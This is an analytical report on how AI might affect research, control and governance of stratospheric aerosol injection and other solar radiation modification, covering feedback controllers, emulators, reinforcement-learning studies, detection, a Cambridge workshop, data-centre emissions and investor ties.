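| Outdoor experiment on how particles form and grow | 3–5 years | Little, apart from planning |
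| Global survey of the stratosphere's composition | 4–6 years | Little: it has to cover several years |
| Outdoor experiment on how particles spread | 4–8 years | Little, apart from planning |

The two outdoor experiments account for at least seven of the ten years, because the roadmap schedules their phases one after the other, with a checkpoint between them. If AI did everything else instantly, the decision would come about three years sooner. Better planning might also save some of the seven years, but researchers studying how particles travel around the globe would still have to wait for the wind to carry them.

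Simulations probably could not replace these experiments, though MacAskill and Moorhouse expect them to replace experiments in some fields. Climate models give different results for SAI partly because nobody has closely observed the particles forming and growing after a deliberate release, and faster computers would not provide that observation. Data from past volcanic eruptions help, but Pinatubo released millions of tonnes at once, whereas aircraft would release far less at a time and keep going for years.

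AI might do more to prevent long delays in climate intervention research than to shorten the fastest possible schedule. Gruener notes that if the instruments for tracking a plume are late, they delay both the experiment and the model improvements that depend on it. If the evidence at a checkpoint is too weak, researchers must repeat the work or stop. AI could help them get an experiment right the first time. But Gruener wants independent stakeholders to set the criteria for what counts as enough evidence, and they will not necessarily negotiate faster because the analysis is ready.

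These times all assume a well-informed decision. A government willing to act on poor evidence could skip the experiments and would need little more than aircraft, sulfur and crews. If AI sped up aircraft design and manufacture, it could hasten the ability to cool the planet more than it hastened knowledge of the effects. That would be asymmetric acceleration within a single technology, though nobody has shown that it will happen.

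If AI and SRM arrive together, the reason is unlikely to be that one sped up the other. Scientists published the first papers on reflecting sunlight in the 1960s, and the basic engineering does not depend on modern AI. Interest in SRM is growing because the planet is warming, which happens to coincide with rapid progress in AI. One technology speeding up another is a better explanation for pairs that both depend mainly on computation.

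### Order of arrival and technology coupling

If technologies arrive close together, their order may matter. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that it would be better for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in almost every field, to arrive before advanced nanotechnology, which would build objects with atomic precision. His reason was that superintelligence, if people could control it, might help them manage nanotechnology safely, while nanotechnology would do much less to make superintelligence safe.

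Suppose nanotechnology and superintelligence each have a 10% chance of causing a disaster when they arrive. If nanotechnology comes first, people face both dangers, and the chance of at least one disaster is 19%. If superintelligence comes first and removes the danger from nanotechnology, the chance is 10%. But hurrying superintelligence would leave less time to make it safe, as Bostrom acknowledged. If that raised its risk to 20%, the preferred order, with superintelligence first, would be slightly worse than the other.

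People cannot always choose the order in which technologies arrive. Bostrom used the term "technology coupling" for cases where developing one technology tends strongly to lead to another, because the second is a necessary step toward the first or an obvious application of it. For example, scientists trying to copy a human brain in software might first learn enough to build a brain-inspired AI that they understood poorly. People who funded the work hoping for a faithful copy might get this more dangerous technology instead.

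AI and SAI are only loosely coupled in this sense, because a state could run SAI without advanced AI, and AI developers do not need SAI. SAI research and SAI use are more closely coupled. Equipment that releases sulfur for an experiment is also an early version of the equipment for cooling the planet, so researchers cannot learn how SAI works without gaining some ability to use it.

*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) proposes that governments and funders influence the order in which technologies arrive, by delaying those that increase risk and favouring those that reduce it. The favoured technologies might make a risky one safer, protect people from its effects, or replace it. For SRM, these could be instruments that detect side effects early, crops that tolerate a change in rainfall, and cheaper ways to cut emissions or remove carbon dioxide.

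The principle is easiest to apply when people agree on which technologies are dangerous. Solar power, for example, is plainly a safer substitute for coal. But SRM would both protect against warming and create new dangers, so whether to speed it up or delay it depends on how that protection compares with the dangers, which the research is meant to establish.

### Should decisions on SRM wait for better AI?

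By Bostrom's reasoning, AI should come first if it would make SRM safer and SRM would do little to make AI safer. Better AI might sharpen forecasts of regional effects and find cheaper ways to avoid warming, so the world would need less SRM or none. AI could also make some of today's work redundant. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of drug discovery, where searching by hand now will soon matter little if AI is about to transform the field.

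Waiting also preserves a choice for future governments, because the risk of termination shock would commit them to continuing a large SRM programme or phasing it out slowly once it had started. A government might prefer not to bind its successors in this way just before a period of upheaval caused by AI. Governments may also have less need to hurry to forestall a reckless actor than people often suppose. The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports research finding that rogue players are unlikely to take control of the Earth's temperature.

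However, the climate will keep changing during the wait for better AI. SRM could lower temperatures later, but it could not restore a species that had died out in the meantime. Nobody knows when AI good enough to justify the wait will arrive. Relying on it could even cause mitigation deterrence, since a government that expects AI to invent cheap carbon removal has an excuse to delay cutting emissions.

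Waiting for better AI could also delay the informed decision. If the whole research programme began now and everything went well, it would finish in about ten years without help from AI. If governments instead waited five years for AI that could do all the modelling and preparation instantly, the outdoor experiments would still take at least seven years, so the decision would come at least twelve years from now. On these figures, waiting saves time only if the better AI arrives within three years.

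Meanwhile, people are already setting precedents. Lazard warns that Europe needs to follow the geopolitics of climate intervention to develop effective rules, and researchers, advocates and funders met privately in Reykjavik to discuss the field's future. Centre for Future Generations' *Towards governance of climate cooling approaches* (2026) offers policymakers four scenarios, set in 2036, to test how they would handle decisions on SAI. The scenarios are not forecasts, but 2036 is also about the earliest that Reflective's programme could finish, so a government could face the decision just as the evidence arrives, or earlier.

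MacAskill and Moorhouse offer criteria for deciding what to leave to future AI. Deferral makes little sense if the problem will arise, or the chance to act will disappear, before AI can help. Early rules can last a long time, as with the last major agreement on outer space, which stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. Treaties take years to negotiate, and officials need time to learn a subject. Some work done now, such as collecting the data that later AI will need, also makes that AI more useful.

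By these criteria, the decision to begin cooling can wait, and good evidence for it will take time to gather anyway. Some of the regional modelling can also wait, since AI may soon do it better and more cheaply. Measurements of the stratosphere need to start early because they take years and future AI would need them. The work up to the end of the small outdoor experiments would cost roughly $100 million to $225 million, which is modest for keeping the option of cooling open.

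Rules about who may decide should not wait either. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that rivals can agree to share power more easily before they know who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's future resources to a 20% chance of all of them, but the winner would have no reason to share afterwards. SRM may offer a similar opportunity because governments do not yet know precisely whose rainfall it would reduce, so many have an interest in rules that would compensate the losers. If accurate AI forecasts let each government know where it stood, those that expected to gain might then refuse to pay.

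The main objection to starting the experiments now is that research makes use more likely. A successful test would produce equipment and expertise, and some people's careers would depend on the next stage. Reflective's checkpoints are meant to stop a programme that the evidence does not support, but they can work only if somebody has the authority to enforce them. Governments would need to create that authority before the larger experiments begin.

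## How does AI change the control of a climate intervention?

Engineers would call running an SAI programme a control problem, because the operator wants to keep something near a target but can act on it only indirectly and sees the result late. *On the Application of Optimal Control Theory to Climate Engineering* (2017) treats a very simple version, in which the average surface temperature stands for the whole climate and the operator can change only the reflectivity of the aerosol layer. The paper also criticises the rather vague way people state the goals and limits of climate engineering. To use an algorithm, with or without AI, the operator must state them as numbers.

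### A feedback loop, year by year

Suppose the world is 2.0°C warmer than in pre-industrial times and would stay that way without SAI. The operator wants to reduce warming to 1.5°C. The operator's climate model predicts that each million tonnes of sulfur dioxide injected per year cools the Earth by 0.1°C, so the operator plans to inject 5 million tonnes a year. But the true figure is 0.08°C. If the operator sticks to the plan, warming settles at 1.6°C. This is an open loop, because the operator never uses measurements to adjust the plan.

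In a closed loop, the operator measures the temperature each year and corrects the next year's injection. Under a cautious rule, the operator might add half a million tonnes for every 0.1°C above the target and subtract the same amount for every 0.1°C below it. The oceans delay the response, so suppose that each year the temperature moves halfway to the level the current injection would eventually produce. In the first year, the temperature falls from 2.0°C to 1.8°C. That is 0.3°C above the target, so the operator adds 1.5 million tonnes and injects 6.5 million in the second year. Under an aggressive rule, the operator would add 2 million tonnes for every 0.1°C.

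| Year | Cautious rule: injection (million tonnes) | Cautious rule: warming | Aggressive rule: injection (million tonnes) | Aggressive rule: warming |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 5.0 | 1.80°C | 5.0 | 1.80°C |
| 2 | 6.5 | 1.64°C | 11.0 | 1.46°C |
| 3 | 7.2 | 1.53°C | 10.2 | 1.32°C |
| 4 | 7.4 | 1.47°C | 6.6 | 1.40°C |
| 5 | 7.2 | 1.45°C | 4.5 | 1.52°C |
| 6 | 7.0 | 1.45°C | 4.9 | 1.56°C |
| 10 | 6.2 | 1.49°C | 6.3 | 1.49°C |

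Both rules approach the right amount, 6.25 million tonnes, although the operator never learns the true figure of 0.08°C. The main reason to use feedback is that it can make up for a faulty model, as *Advocating Feedback Control for Human-Earth System Applications* (Cavraro, 2024) argues for climate policy in general. But the aggressive rule overshoots badly because it responds to warmth that earlier injections were already going to remove.

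Natural variation makes the problem worse. If a year is 0.1°C warmer by chance, the cautious rule adds half a million unnecessary tonnes, and the aggressive rule adds 2 million, about a third of the programme. The operator could average several years to smooth out the noise, but would then respond later to real changes. No algorithm can avoid this trade-off completely, but a better forecast of how the climate will respond would make it less severe, and AI might provide one.

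### More than one target

The regional effects of SAI depend on where the particles go, so the controllers in many simulations have three targets: the global average temperature, the temperature difference between the northern and southern hemispheres, and the temperature difference between the equator and the poles. Cavraro describes how injections at four latitudes, 15° and 30° north and south, can adjust all three. If the north is too warm compared with the south, for example, the controller shifts some of the injection northwards.

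Much like the example, these controllers start from a first guess, then correct it using both the latest error and the sum of past errors. Quan, Koll and colleagues (2025), in *Solar Geoengineering Strategies Based on Reinforcement Learning*, point out that researchers have to tune them by hand, and that nobody has used one to control more than three climate objectives at once. The controllers keep regional temperatures fairly stable but do less well with rainfall. A government that cared about the monsoon, the Sahel and Arctic ice at once would want something more flexible.

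### Emulators

Testing thousands of injection plans on a full climate model takes too long. Even HadCM3, an older model that runs far faster than most, takes about 15 hours on one processor to simulate a year. An emulator is a much faster approximation that researchers fit to the results of a full model.

*A Climate Intervention Dynamical Emulator (CIDER) for scenario space exploration* (Farley, MacMartin and colleagues, 2026) presents an emulator of stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) that runs on a laptop. The user enters an injection rate for each of seven latitudes. CIDER estimates how much sunlight the particles would block, then how much the global temperature and rainfall would change. It maps those changes using a fixed pattern for each injection latitude and adds the maps together. It closely reproduced a full simulation of several countries injecting without coordination, a case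 that was not in its training data. But it leaves out how SAI would change the seasons, the difference between day and night, and natural variability, so Farley and colleagues don't intend it to replace full models.

CIDER fits a small number of equations and is hardly AI in the modern sense. Neural networks could capture more complicated responses if they had enough examples to learn from. *Spatiotemporal Pyramid Flow Matching for Climate Emulation* (2025) introduced ClimateSuite, which contains 33,739 simulated years from ten climate models and is the first machine-learning dataset to include SAI. In *AI for Safe Climate Cooling* (2026), Roesch, Bommer and colleagues propose adapting NeuralGCM, which combines physical equations with a neural network, to assess the risks of SRM quickly. They also want to use methods that show which patterns the network relies on, so experts can spot physics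 it has learned wrongly.

An emulator can make large errors outside the conditions it was trained on. Dubey, Abbot and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Optimizing Geoengineering Interventions Using Differentiable Climate Models*, warmed the ocean surface by 4°C in three models. The land warmed by 3.8°C in a physics-based model and by 3.9°C in NeuralGCM, but by only 1.8°C in LUCIE, an emulator trained entirely on a record of past weather. The closest event to SAI in such a record is a volcanic eruption. *Optimal scenario design for climate emulation* (2026) reports that an emulator made smaller errors when trained on simulations designed for the purpose than when trained on simulations of the standard emissions scenarios. Even then, the emulator can be no more accurate about the real Earth than the model it copies.

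### Learned control policies

In reinforcement learning, an algorithm tries actions, receives a score and gradually changes its behaviour to score higher. *Stratospheric Aerosol Injection as a Deep Reinforcement Learning Problem* (Schroeder de Witt and Hornigold, 2019) proposed using this method to control SAI, but included only preliminary simulations. Each simulated year, the algorithm would choose one of ten injection levels for each of 73 latitude bands. It would train on a neural emulator of the climate model HadCM3, and researchers would then check its policy in the full model. *Utilizing AI emulators* (Agrawal and Schroder de Witt, 2023) later described a project to build the emulator and use it to learn injection strategies.

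Quan and colleagues connected a learning algorithm directly to a global climate model. Every month, a neural network received a map of how far temperature and the balance of rainfall and evaporation had moved from the present day, then set the amount of aerosol at seven latitudes. The researchers abruptly doubled carbon dioxide in the model and trained the network on the same 30 years repeatedly. Its score improved from −400 to −99 after 34 attempts, where zero would be perfect. The network also learned to vary the aerosol over time to overcome the oceans' slow response.

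Those attempts add up to 1,020 simulated years. A real operator could not restart the Earth, so nearly all the learning would have to happen in models and would include their mistakes. This model was also simple, and its winds did not move the particles. Quan and colleagues compared the network only with a constant dose, so they did not show that it beats the usual controllers. They warn that a learned policy is not guaranteed to be stable and may be hard for people to understand. They also had to score the network on five-year averages, because otherwise it might have learned to raise its score by suppressing the climate's natural ups and downs.

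Dubey and colleagues used a climate model that can calculate how a small change in any input would alter the result. An algorithm can use this to work out which way to adjust all its inputs at once. They warmed the model's ocean by 4°C, then let the algorithm cool the sea surface in five bands of latitude and choose new amounts of cooling every eight days. In two-year simulations, it removed about 92% of the warming over land.

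The choice of goal strongly affected rainfall, though neither goal included it. When the researchers asked the algorithm only for the right average land temperature, it concentrated its cooling at the equator and dried out the tropical rain belt. When they asked for the right pattern of land temperatures, it spread the cooling more evenly, and the error in equatorial rainfall was almost ten times smaller. Both versions removed nearly the same share of the average warming, so someone who checked only the average temperature would not have noticed the difference.

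Making the method more sophisticated brought smaller gains. The learned pattern left about a quarter less squared error in land temperature, and about 30% less in rainfall, than the same total cooling spread evenly over the five bands. Holding each band's cooling constant at its average worked as well as changing it every eight days. Seven bands gave better temperatures than five, but 30 separate patches of ocean gave worse results, perhaps because the search was harder. Dubey and colleagues cooled the sea directly in their model, without simulating particles or the ocean's response, and they describe the work as a demonstration of an algorithm that can't be deployed as it stands.

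### Monitoring and attribution

A controller needs measurements, and so do governments that want to know what another country is doing. *Classifying detectability and time of emergence across different Stratospheric Aerosol Injection strategies* (Petchetti and Visioni, 2026) tested how soon a simple machine-learning program could identify an SAI strategy from its effects on the climate. It used simulations of five strategies, such as injecting at the equator or at 60° north and south, all with the same global temperature target. The program's inputs were yearly averages of temperature, rainfall and polar sea ice.

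The program needed about 8 to 14 years of SAI to reliably tell the five strategies apart. At its best, it was right 87% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The real delay could be shorter or longer, because all the strategies were simulated in one climate model, with only three simulations of each. Petchetti and Visioni also cite studies of easier questions, in which a program could tell within about a decade whether SAI was happening, and within about two years which latitude a country acting alone was using.

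If countries agreed on a strategy and one of them secretly switched to another, the others might not be able to detect the change from the climate alone for a decade. Measuring the particles should reveal it much sooner, but that requires instruments as well as algorithms. Reflective estimates that new systems for observing the stratosphere would take three to eight years to develop, while the modelling needed to work out what they could detect would take only 12 to 18 months.

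### What Stardust proposes to control

In April, researchers at the start-up Stardust published requirements for SAI systems (Waxman, Spector and colleagues, 2026, *A proposal for the safety and controllability requirements*). They say an operator should be able to change the pattern of reflected sunlight significantly within a month. They judge performance on averages over one month and about 1,000 km, because the stratosphere mixes particles roughly that far north to south in a month. On that scale, the operator should be able to predict the particles' effect on sunlight to within 10%.

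Waxman and colleagues also want the system to allow separate injection rates in bands of 20° of latitude. They set no such requirement for longitude, because winds would probably spread the particles around the globe too fast to control. They want the system to be able to control the difference between the hemispheres to within 0.2 watts per square metre. In one set of model results, an imbalance of that size would move the tropical rain belt by about 0.2° of latitude, or about 20 km.

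Two of the requirements conflict. After the last injection, the particles' effect should fall to about a third within a year and almost disappear within five. At that rate, only about 8% of the layer falls out in the first month. For an operator with enough aircraft, monthly adjustment would therefore work much better for adding cooling than for reducing it.

Waxman and colleagues set their strictest requirements on reflected sunlight because they can calculate it well. They do not promise a particular climate, partly because natural variation can hide the effects of SAI on a region for years or even decades. The proposal leaves open the most political questions, such as which pattern of cooling to aim for and which harms to avoid first, and it leaves regulation to governments. It also does not specify how confident anyone should be that a system meets the requirements before using it.

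Stardust's researchers have a commercial interest in making controllability the test, since the company is developing its own particles. They suggest, for example, that tagging particles would be useful because observers could trace them to the time and place of release. Kushnir and three co-authors, two of whom also worked on the requirements, argue in an article this month that engineered particles could help build the measurement tools any decision would need. Tags would help to enforce an agreement, provided that other countries could read them without relying on the company.

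### The Cambridge workshop

The fullest discussion of how AI could change the risks of SRM comes from a two-day workshop in March 2023 at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which Futerman and Beard describe in *Report of a workshop on Managing the contribution of Solar Radiation Modification*. Over the previous winter, participants in an online exercise had written stories about SRM between 2030 and 2050, and were encouraged to concentrate on futures with a higher risk of global catastrophe. At the workshop, many of the same people and some other experts discussed the stories in small groups. Three sessions covered governance, catastrophic risk and the people who might change the outcome, and a plenary followed.

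Futerman wrote the report from notes taken in each group, using letters to show which group had made each point. The organisers asked for plausible scenarios rather than likely ones and left participants to decide what "plausible" meant. Every route to catastrophe that participants discussed involved severe climate impacts, termination shock or conflict between states. Participants also thought SRM could lower the risk of catastrophe by limiting climate damage, and Futerman does not try to judge whether SRM would raise or lower the risk overall.

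Participants expected AI to help with observing, calibrating and controlling SRM. This could make deployment safer, reduce climate damage and give governments more options for avoiding conflict, although more options would also give them more to disagree about. More precise control could increase suspicion that a programme was a weapon, and the public might distrust a system it could not understand.

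Some participants thought governments could use automation to "depoliticise" SRM. If an algorithm chose the injections, no country would seem responsible for them, and SRM might look less like a way to exercise power. That could prevent some conflicts even if that impression was false.

Finally, people might trust AI too much and let it run what the report calls "wild" deployments, including sudden changes in where particles go, rival programmes that work against each other, and too much cooling. AI systems often behave unexpectedly in conditions they were not trained on, and participants thought the danger would be greater if several algorithms had to respond to one another or to programmes run by people. Governments might also keep a faulty system because replacing it would hurt them politically. Futerman and Beard caution that nobody at the workshop assessed whether SRM offers enough degrees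 of freedom (independent choices about where, when and how much to inject) for this to be a problem.

All this is expert conjecture, and the report attributes the points about AI to only one discussion group. The conjecture is useful as a list of possibilities, some of which can be checked against later work on the stratosphere.

### What the stratosphere allows

The doubt about degrees of freedom was justified, at least for SAI. Winds spread the particles around the globe, so an operator cannot treat two countries on the same latitude differently. Injections at neighbouring latitudes also have similar effects. Farley and colleagues cite research showing that, in one leading climate model, some combination of injections at seven latitudes can reproduce the outcome of any strategy. The 73 independent bands in the 2019 proposal would mostly have given the algorithm different ways to produce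 the same outcomes.

The particles' long life also limits how quickly a fault can do harm. If particles last about a year, a faulty controller that doubles the injection rate makes the layer about 8% thicker after a month and about 63% thicker after a year. A simple cap on how much the injections may change each month would prevent most erratic behaviour. A steady error is more dangerous. A controller that injected slightly too much into one hemisphere for several years could shift tropical rain, and people might well mistake the change for natural variation.

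Several controllers could cause trouble even without AI. If two countries in the earlier example both aim for 1.5°C and each follows the cautious rule without telling the other, both respond to the same error and together react twice as strongly as either intended. If one country aims for 1.5°C and the other for 1.0°C, the first stops injecting while the second keeps adding particles until warming falls to 1.0°C. The first country can't prevent this because nobody can take the particles back out. Määttänen, Ravetta and colleagues (2026) have begun to study such cases in *Idealized modeling of stratospheric aerosol injection deployment scenarios with two non-cooperative actors*, using an automatic controller to represent each country. Better forecasts would help the two countries foresee this outcome, but they would still have to agree on a temperature.

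Marine cloud brightening leaves more room for erratic control because the salt particles last only days and an operator could treat each stretch of ocean differently. An algorithm could therefore change its plan every week in dozens of places. Dubey and colleagues got poor results with 30 patches of ocean, which suggests that more freedom does not automatically lead to better control.

AI could realistically make SAI safer to deploy, but only modestly. Feedback already corrects many errors, and AI could improve on it by testing more plans in advance and helping to control rainfall as well as temperature. Governments would also have more to disagree about, mostly a few broad choices: how much to cool, how to divide the cooling between north and south, and whether to favour the tropics or the poles.

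The fear that SAI could be used as a precise weapon has much less basis. No algorithm could use SAI to cause a drought in one chosen country and spare others at the same latitude. An operator could still do great harm by cooling one hemisphere more than the other, but that would affect many countries, probably including some of its allies. People may still suspect that a precise weapon exists even though it is physically impossible. Waxman and colleagues hope that controllability will help earn public trust, whereas Futerman and Beard advise people in the field not to exaggerate how controllable SRM is, since governments are more likely to compete over something they think they can steer.

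Automating SAI can hide its politics but cannot remove them, because somebody has to define the score that the algorithm optimises. Schroeder de Witt and Hornigold suggested scoring a policy by the worst change anywhere on Earth. Quan and colleagues averaged around each line of latitude before measuring the change, so a drought in India could cancel out extra rain in Mexico. This shortcut is reasonable in a first experiment, but using it in a real programme would be a political decision, because it could leave some regions' crop losses out of the score.

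## What do the two fields share in energy, money and people?

AI and SRM could affect each other even if no algorithm controlled an injection. AI runs on electricity, much of it from fossil fuels, so it adds to the warming that SRM would mask. Some investors fund both fields. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX builds satellites and develops AI, has proposed cooling the planet with "AI satellites". Shared investors or owners would be a common cause of developments in both fields, while the energy link is a one-way effect of AI on SRM.

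### Emissions from data centres

In November, researchers at Harvard published an estimate of emissions from the largest US data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI and other online services. Dominici (2026), in *The Hidden Energy and Carbon Footprint of the Data Centers Powering AI*, explains that there was no reliable public list of these buildings, so the team compiled its own list of 403 and checked each one against satellite images. The researchers estimated how much electricity each building used between May 2024 and April 2025, then calculated the emissions from the mix of power plants on its regional grid. They estimated that the buildings used about 1.8% of US electricity and that generating it released about 25.7 million tonnes of carbon dioxide (range 21 to 31 million), roughly as much as Denmark emits.

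*Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2026), a draft from June, gave a much higher range of 37 to 54 million tonnes for the same amount of electricity. It attributed 545 grams of carbon dioxide to each kilowatt-hour, well above the US average. The published figure is 314 grams, slightly below the average, according to EconoTimes' *Study Ties U.S. Data Centers to 25.7 Million Metric Tons of CO2* (2026). A rough check supports the lower figure. Gas supplied 38% of the electricity at about 400 grams per kilowatt-hour, and coal supplied 15% at about 1,000. Together they add about 300 grams to the average kilowatt-hour.

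The total includes other computing, which the researchers could not separate from AI, so it overstates AI's share. But it leaves out many smaller data centres and everything built since April 2025. Xiao, Fuso Nerini and colleagues (2025), in *Environmental impact and net-zero pathways for sustainable artificial intelligence servers*, estimated that AI servers alone could add 24 to 44 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year in the United States.

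Warming rises almost in proportion to the total carbon dioxide people have emitted. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's best estimate is 0.45°C for every 1,000 billion tonnes. A year of emissions from the 403 data centres therefore warms the planet by about 0.00001°C. Emissions of 50 million tonnes a year, near the top of the draft's range, would add about 0.00002°C a year, or 0.002°C over a century.

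Data centres produce about half a percent of the world's carbon dioxide from burning fuel, according to Techstrong's *Big Tech Was Green Until AI Needed a Few More Gigawatts* (2026), but they are among the fastest-growing sources. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Data Center Power Play* (2026) projects that without stronger clean energy policies, data centres will raise US power-plant emissions by 19% to 29% by 2035.

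| Source of emissions | Carbon dioxide per year (million tonnes) | Warming added per year |
|---|---:|---:|
| 403 large US data centres, 2024–25 | 25.7 | 0.00001°C |
| All data centres worldwide, today | about 180 | 0.00008°C |
| Extra US power-plant emissions due to data centres, 2035 | 229–342 | 0.0001–0.00015°C |
| All human activity, today | about 40,000 | 0.018°C |

Ten years of data-centre emissions at the top of the 2035 range would add about 0.0015°C of warming. The operator in the earlier feedback example wanted to remove 0.5°C, more than 300 times as much. No government would start an SRM programme, or noticeably enlarge one, because of the warming from data centres' emissions.

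The Harvard method gives each data centre an average share of its grid's emissions, which may understate the effect of new demand. An extra data centre could keep an old coal plant open or justify a new gas plant that runs for decades. Heatmap's *The Future Climate Benefits of AI Are Worth the Risks* (2026) reports, for example, that Google is working with a developer on a gas plant of nearly a gigawatt for a campus in Texas.

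Suppose a one-gigawatt coal plant that runs 60% of the time stays open five years after cleaner power was due to replace it. It would emit about 26 million extra tonnes, as much as the 403 data centres emitted in one year. A thousand such delays would warm the planet by only 0.01°C.

Delayed closures matter more for national targets. *Data Crunch*, a report by the campaign group Center for Biological Diversity, projects that data centres could emit over 350 million tonnes in 2035, 44% of what the US climate target would allow the whole power sector. Other electricity users would have to cut emissions much faster for the country to meet the target.

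### Climate pledges and mitigation deterrence

The AI boom has already made it harder for technology companies to keep their climate pledges. Google's emissions were over 50% higher in 2024 than five years earlier, although it worked harder than its peers to buy clean power. *Study estimates magnitude of US data center pollution* (Borenstein and McDermott, 2026) cites a campaign group's finding that the biggest technology companies' electricity use rose by 240% between 2022 and 2025. At the UN climate talks in Antalya in November, the Turkish hosts and the International Telecommunication Union launched a voluntary pledge to run data centres on clean power and disclose their emissions.

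If some of the world's richest companies abandon their climate targets, other companies and governments may see less reason to keep theirs, and SRM will look more necessary. But people who promote research on climate intervention have had many other reasons to lose faith in emission cuts. Joshua Elliott, whose initiative organised the Reykjavik summit, told Heatmap News that the world had passed every reasonable threshold for a safe climate under existing plans, and called Donald Trump's second election a "nail in the coffin".

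Mitigation deterrence can happen even if nobody ever uses the expected remedy. Worry about it helped make SRM a taboo subject. The climate scientist Jessica Wan told O'Callaghan (2026), in *'It's extremely controversial'*, that people have typically seen geoengineering as a way to deter mitigation. Lazard, Bissett and Dyke (2025), in *Geoengineering*, warn that it could undermine urgent changes to the economy. According to Noema's *Inside Silicon Valley’s Grand Ambitions To Control Our Planet’s Thermostat*, the fossil fuel industry has admitted investing in geoengineering so it could continue business as usual. That is good evidence of a motive, but it does not show how much emissions rose as a result.

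AI can serve as the same kind of excuse. The president of an AI trade association told Borenstein and McDermott that AI will solve data centres' energy problems and lead to unknown advances against climate change. The UN climate chief, Simon Stiell, had already answered such arguments at the launch of the Antalya pledge, where he said, "Claims about future emissions savings cannot excuse rising pollution now".

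Discouraging emissions cuts even slightly would add more than the direct emissions. If the promise of a remedy kept world emissions just 1% higher than they would otherwise be, that would add about 400 million tonnes a year, more than the highest projection of emissions from US data centres in 2035. But nobody has isolated the effect of either technology on emissions, and talk of something as drastic as SRM might also frighten people into supporting deeper cuts.

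Two promised fixes, AI and SRM, would not necessarily delay emissions cuts more than one would, since a government that wants to delay needs only one excuse. They could do more harm in sequence. A government might put off cuts because it expects AI to deliver cheap clean energy, then find that the savings are too small or too late. By then SRM might be the only quick way to lower temperatures, and the government would be tempted to start before there was enough evidence. This is conjecture, but it is a more plausible way for AI to lead to SRM than through the warming caused by data centres' emissions.

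AI might also save far more emissions than it causes. Former US vice-president Al Gore told Borenstein and McDermott that a study by the economist Nicholas Stern predicted savings of 6% to 9% of greenhouse gas emissions by 2030. Even a tenth of that would more than offset what all data centres emit today. But the emissions are already happening, while the savings are a forecast that depends on people using AI to save energy and materials. Efficiency also makes products cheaper, so people may buy more of them, which would reduce the savings.

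Muller (2026), in *Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy*, estimates that pollution from US data centres does about $25 billion of damage a year. Muller's preliminary comparison suggests that AI's share of that damage is small compared with the productivity gains it might bring. But higher productivity doesn't by itself lower emissions, and a richer economy could emit more. AI could therefore raise or lower the demand for SRM, and the forecasts are too uncertain to say which.

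### Who pays for both?

*Global cooling startup raises $60M to test sun-reflecting technology* (Hiar and Mathiesen, 2025) reports that Stardust's second funding round brought its total to $75 million. Lowercarbon Capital, a climate fund co-founded by the billionaire Chris Sacca, led the round. Other investors included the Agnelli family's holding company, Exor, and Matt Cohler, a former Facebook executive. Stardust's first backer, AWZ Ventures, has ties to the defence and intelligence sectors, according to SRM360.

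Hiar (2025), in *Betting on climate failure, these investors could earn billions*, counted $115.8 million in funding for nine start-ups whose technology could limit sunlight. Stardust received nearly 65% of it. Reflect Orbital, which is developing orbiting mirrors to light industrial sites at night, received $28.7 million, and the other seven shared about $12 million.

A few investors have documented ties to both fields. The clearest case is Nebular, a New York fund that put more than $1 million into Stardust and also backs start-ups that want to build robots and data centres in space. Lux Capital has invested in Reflect Orbital and in Anduril and Saildrone, which make autonomous defence systems. Sequoia Capital has backed both Reflect Orbital and OpenAI.

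The ties through Reflect Orbital are weaker than they look, because Lux and Sequoia may have invested only because they expected people to pay for light at night. The company's mirrors could also be turned to reflect sunlight away from the Earth, and an executive told Hiar that whether to do this was "more of a business decision" than a technical one.

Other connections suggest only a shared background. Cohler worked at Facebook long before it became a major AI developer. Luke Iseman, who co-founded Make Sunsets, used to work at Y Combinator, a start-up incubator that Sam Altman ran before devoting himself to OpenAI. Tim Draper, who funds Make Sunsets, was an early investor in Tesla and Skype. These people came from the same industry and may share its taste for risky projects, but that doesn't mean AI fortunes are paying for SRM.

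Shared money is a weak common cause so far. If Nebular's stake is close to $1 million, it makes up less than 2% of what Stardust has raised. OpenAI raised $62.5 billion in 2025 alone, over 500 times the total for all nine start-ups, so what happens to SRM investors is unlikely to affect AI. What happens to AI investors could easily affect SRM, because SRM companies need so little money. Kloosterman (2026) reports in *What happened to Make Sunsets?* that the company has 13 months of cash left. One investor made rich by AI could keep Make Sunsets going for years or fund several new rivals to Stardust, and a crash in AI shares could make such investors disappear.

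Investors' goals for the company may matter more than the source of their money. Stardust's backers get a return only if some government uses its system for years. Finn Murphy, the founder of Nebular, told Hiar that there is no demand for the product yet and that "you have to go and create the product" first. He also said it would be better if nobody needed SRM and the fund lost its money as a result. Gernot Wagner, a climate economist at Columbia University, told Temple, in *How one controversial startup hopes to cool the planet*, that financial pressure could "drive the timelines". Stardust's chief executive, Yanai Yedvab, says the company took money only from people who accept its cautious approach, and only as much as its first stratospheric tests required.

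Stardust is trying to shape the rules for its future market. Young (2026), in *Solar geoengineering start-up Stardust has raised $75m*, reports that the company has hired a Washington lobbying firm to seek regulation and possible government contracts. Stardust wants to make, release and monitor the particles. A government that bought all three services would depend on the seller to find out whether the particles worked, and would have trouble switching suppliers if Stardust held the patents. Keith and Visioni, who have studied SRM for decades, dispute some companies' technical claims and oppose leaving SRM development to private firms.

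### Musk's satellites

On 3 November 2025, Musk wrote on X that a large group of solar-powered AI satellites could prevent global warming by making "tiny adjustments" to the sunlight reaching the Earth. Benzinga's *Elon Musk Warns Clean Energy Alone Won't Stop Earth's Climate Crisis* (2026) quotes his August 2026 proposal for "sentient satellites", which machines on the Moon would launch to a point between the Earth and the Sun. He thought people had about 50 years to act.

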